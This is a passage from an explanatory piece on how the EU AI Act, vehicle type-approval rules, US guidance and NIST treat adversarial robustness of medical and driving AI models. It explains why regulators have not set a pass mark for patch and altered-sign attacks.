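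The Act requires developers to test a high-risk system before sale, using measures and thresholds that are defined in advance and suit the system's purpose. Developers must also tell users what level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity they tested. But the Act does not prescribe an attack, a patch size or a minimum score. A developer could set a threshold for faint noise, meet it, and argue that patches were not a relevant risk. The assessment body could challenge that argument, but the law sets no number for it to enforce.

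The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may also exclude the people with the best access, such as the dermatologist in Finlayson and colleagues' example, who is authorised to use the camera and the software. The later wording on adversarial examples applies regardless of who made them, so a developer could reasonably be expected to consider dishonest users too. Regulators and courts have not yet settled the question.

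### Altered signs under vehicle rules

Cars are on a separate list in the AI Act because the EU already approves each type of vehicle before sale. Article 15(5) does not apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Airport security equipment, including baggage scanners, is on the same list.

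UN Regulation 155 has covered all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024. To have a vehicle approved, the manufacturer must show that it manages cybersecurity throughout the vehicle's life, assess the risks to that type of vehicle, and test whether its protective measures work. The approval authority also runs its own checks. The required tests depend on the risks and protections that the manufacturer has identified.

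It is unclear whether a sticker on a stop sign is one of those risks. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection against cyber threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components, and a sticker on a sign does not touch the vehicle. An annex lists threats that manufacturers must consider, mostly involving communications, software updates and stored data. The closest example is using a magnet to interfere with a gearbox sensor. Like an altered sign, the magnet feeds false information to a working sensor, so a manufacturer could reasonably treat altered signs the same way, but the annex does not mention them.

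The United States does not apply this regulation, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles. In 2022 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, published voluntary advice that is closer to the research on patches. It includes altered road signs and false detections by machine-learning systems among the sensor risks manufacturers should consider.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, design errors or random hardware faults. The developer sets safety requirements for a particular system and gathers evidence that the system meets them. That evidence could include adversarial tests, but the specification does not set a common pass mark, and no law requires manufacturers to follow it.

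### Why a pass mark is difficult to set

The FDA's draft and the AI Act both use the term "evasion", which NIST also uses for attacks that alter a model's input after training. NIST's 2025 report on adversarial machine learning defines such terms, but it is voluntary and requires no tests. According to the report, stronger attacks have defeated most of the many defences proposed against evasion, which helps to explain why regulators have avoided firm requirements. NIST identifies three approaches that have resisted attacks better: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (related to the voting defence described earlier) and formal verification. The first two reduce accuracy, and the third takes too much computation for large models.

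A law that required medical models to resist every patch would ban nearly all such models. A less demanding standard would have to specify the attack in detail. If a regulator required 60% certified accuracy, *PatchCleanser* would pass on everyday photographs with a patch covering 2% of the image, but fail badly with a patch 112 pixels wide. The regulator would also have to decide whether missed disease should count for more than a false alarm in a medical model, and whether to count missed frames or missed stops for a car.

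A fixed test could also become outdated. Developers would design their models to pass it, and a new attack might defeat a model that had passed the year before. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends repeating security tests at regular intervals after release, such as yearly, and regular retesting would suit adversarial tests too.

Regulators could require developers to publish results for a standard set of attacks, including a plain grey patch as a control, without setting a pass mark. A hospital could then compare two products before buying one. The AI Act requires developers to tell users about robustness, but each developer can choose its own measure, so the figures may not be comparable.
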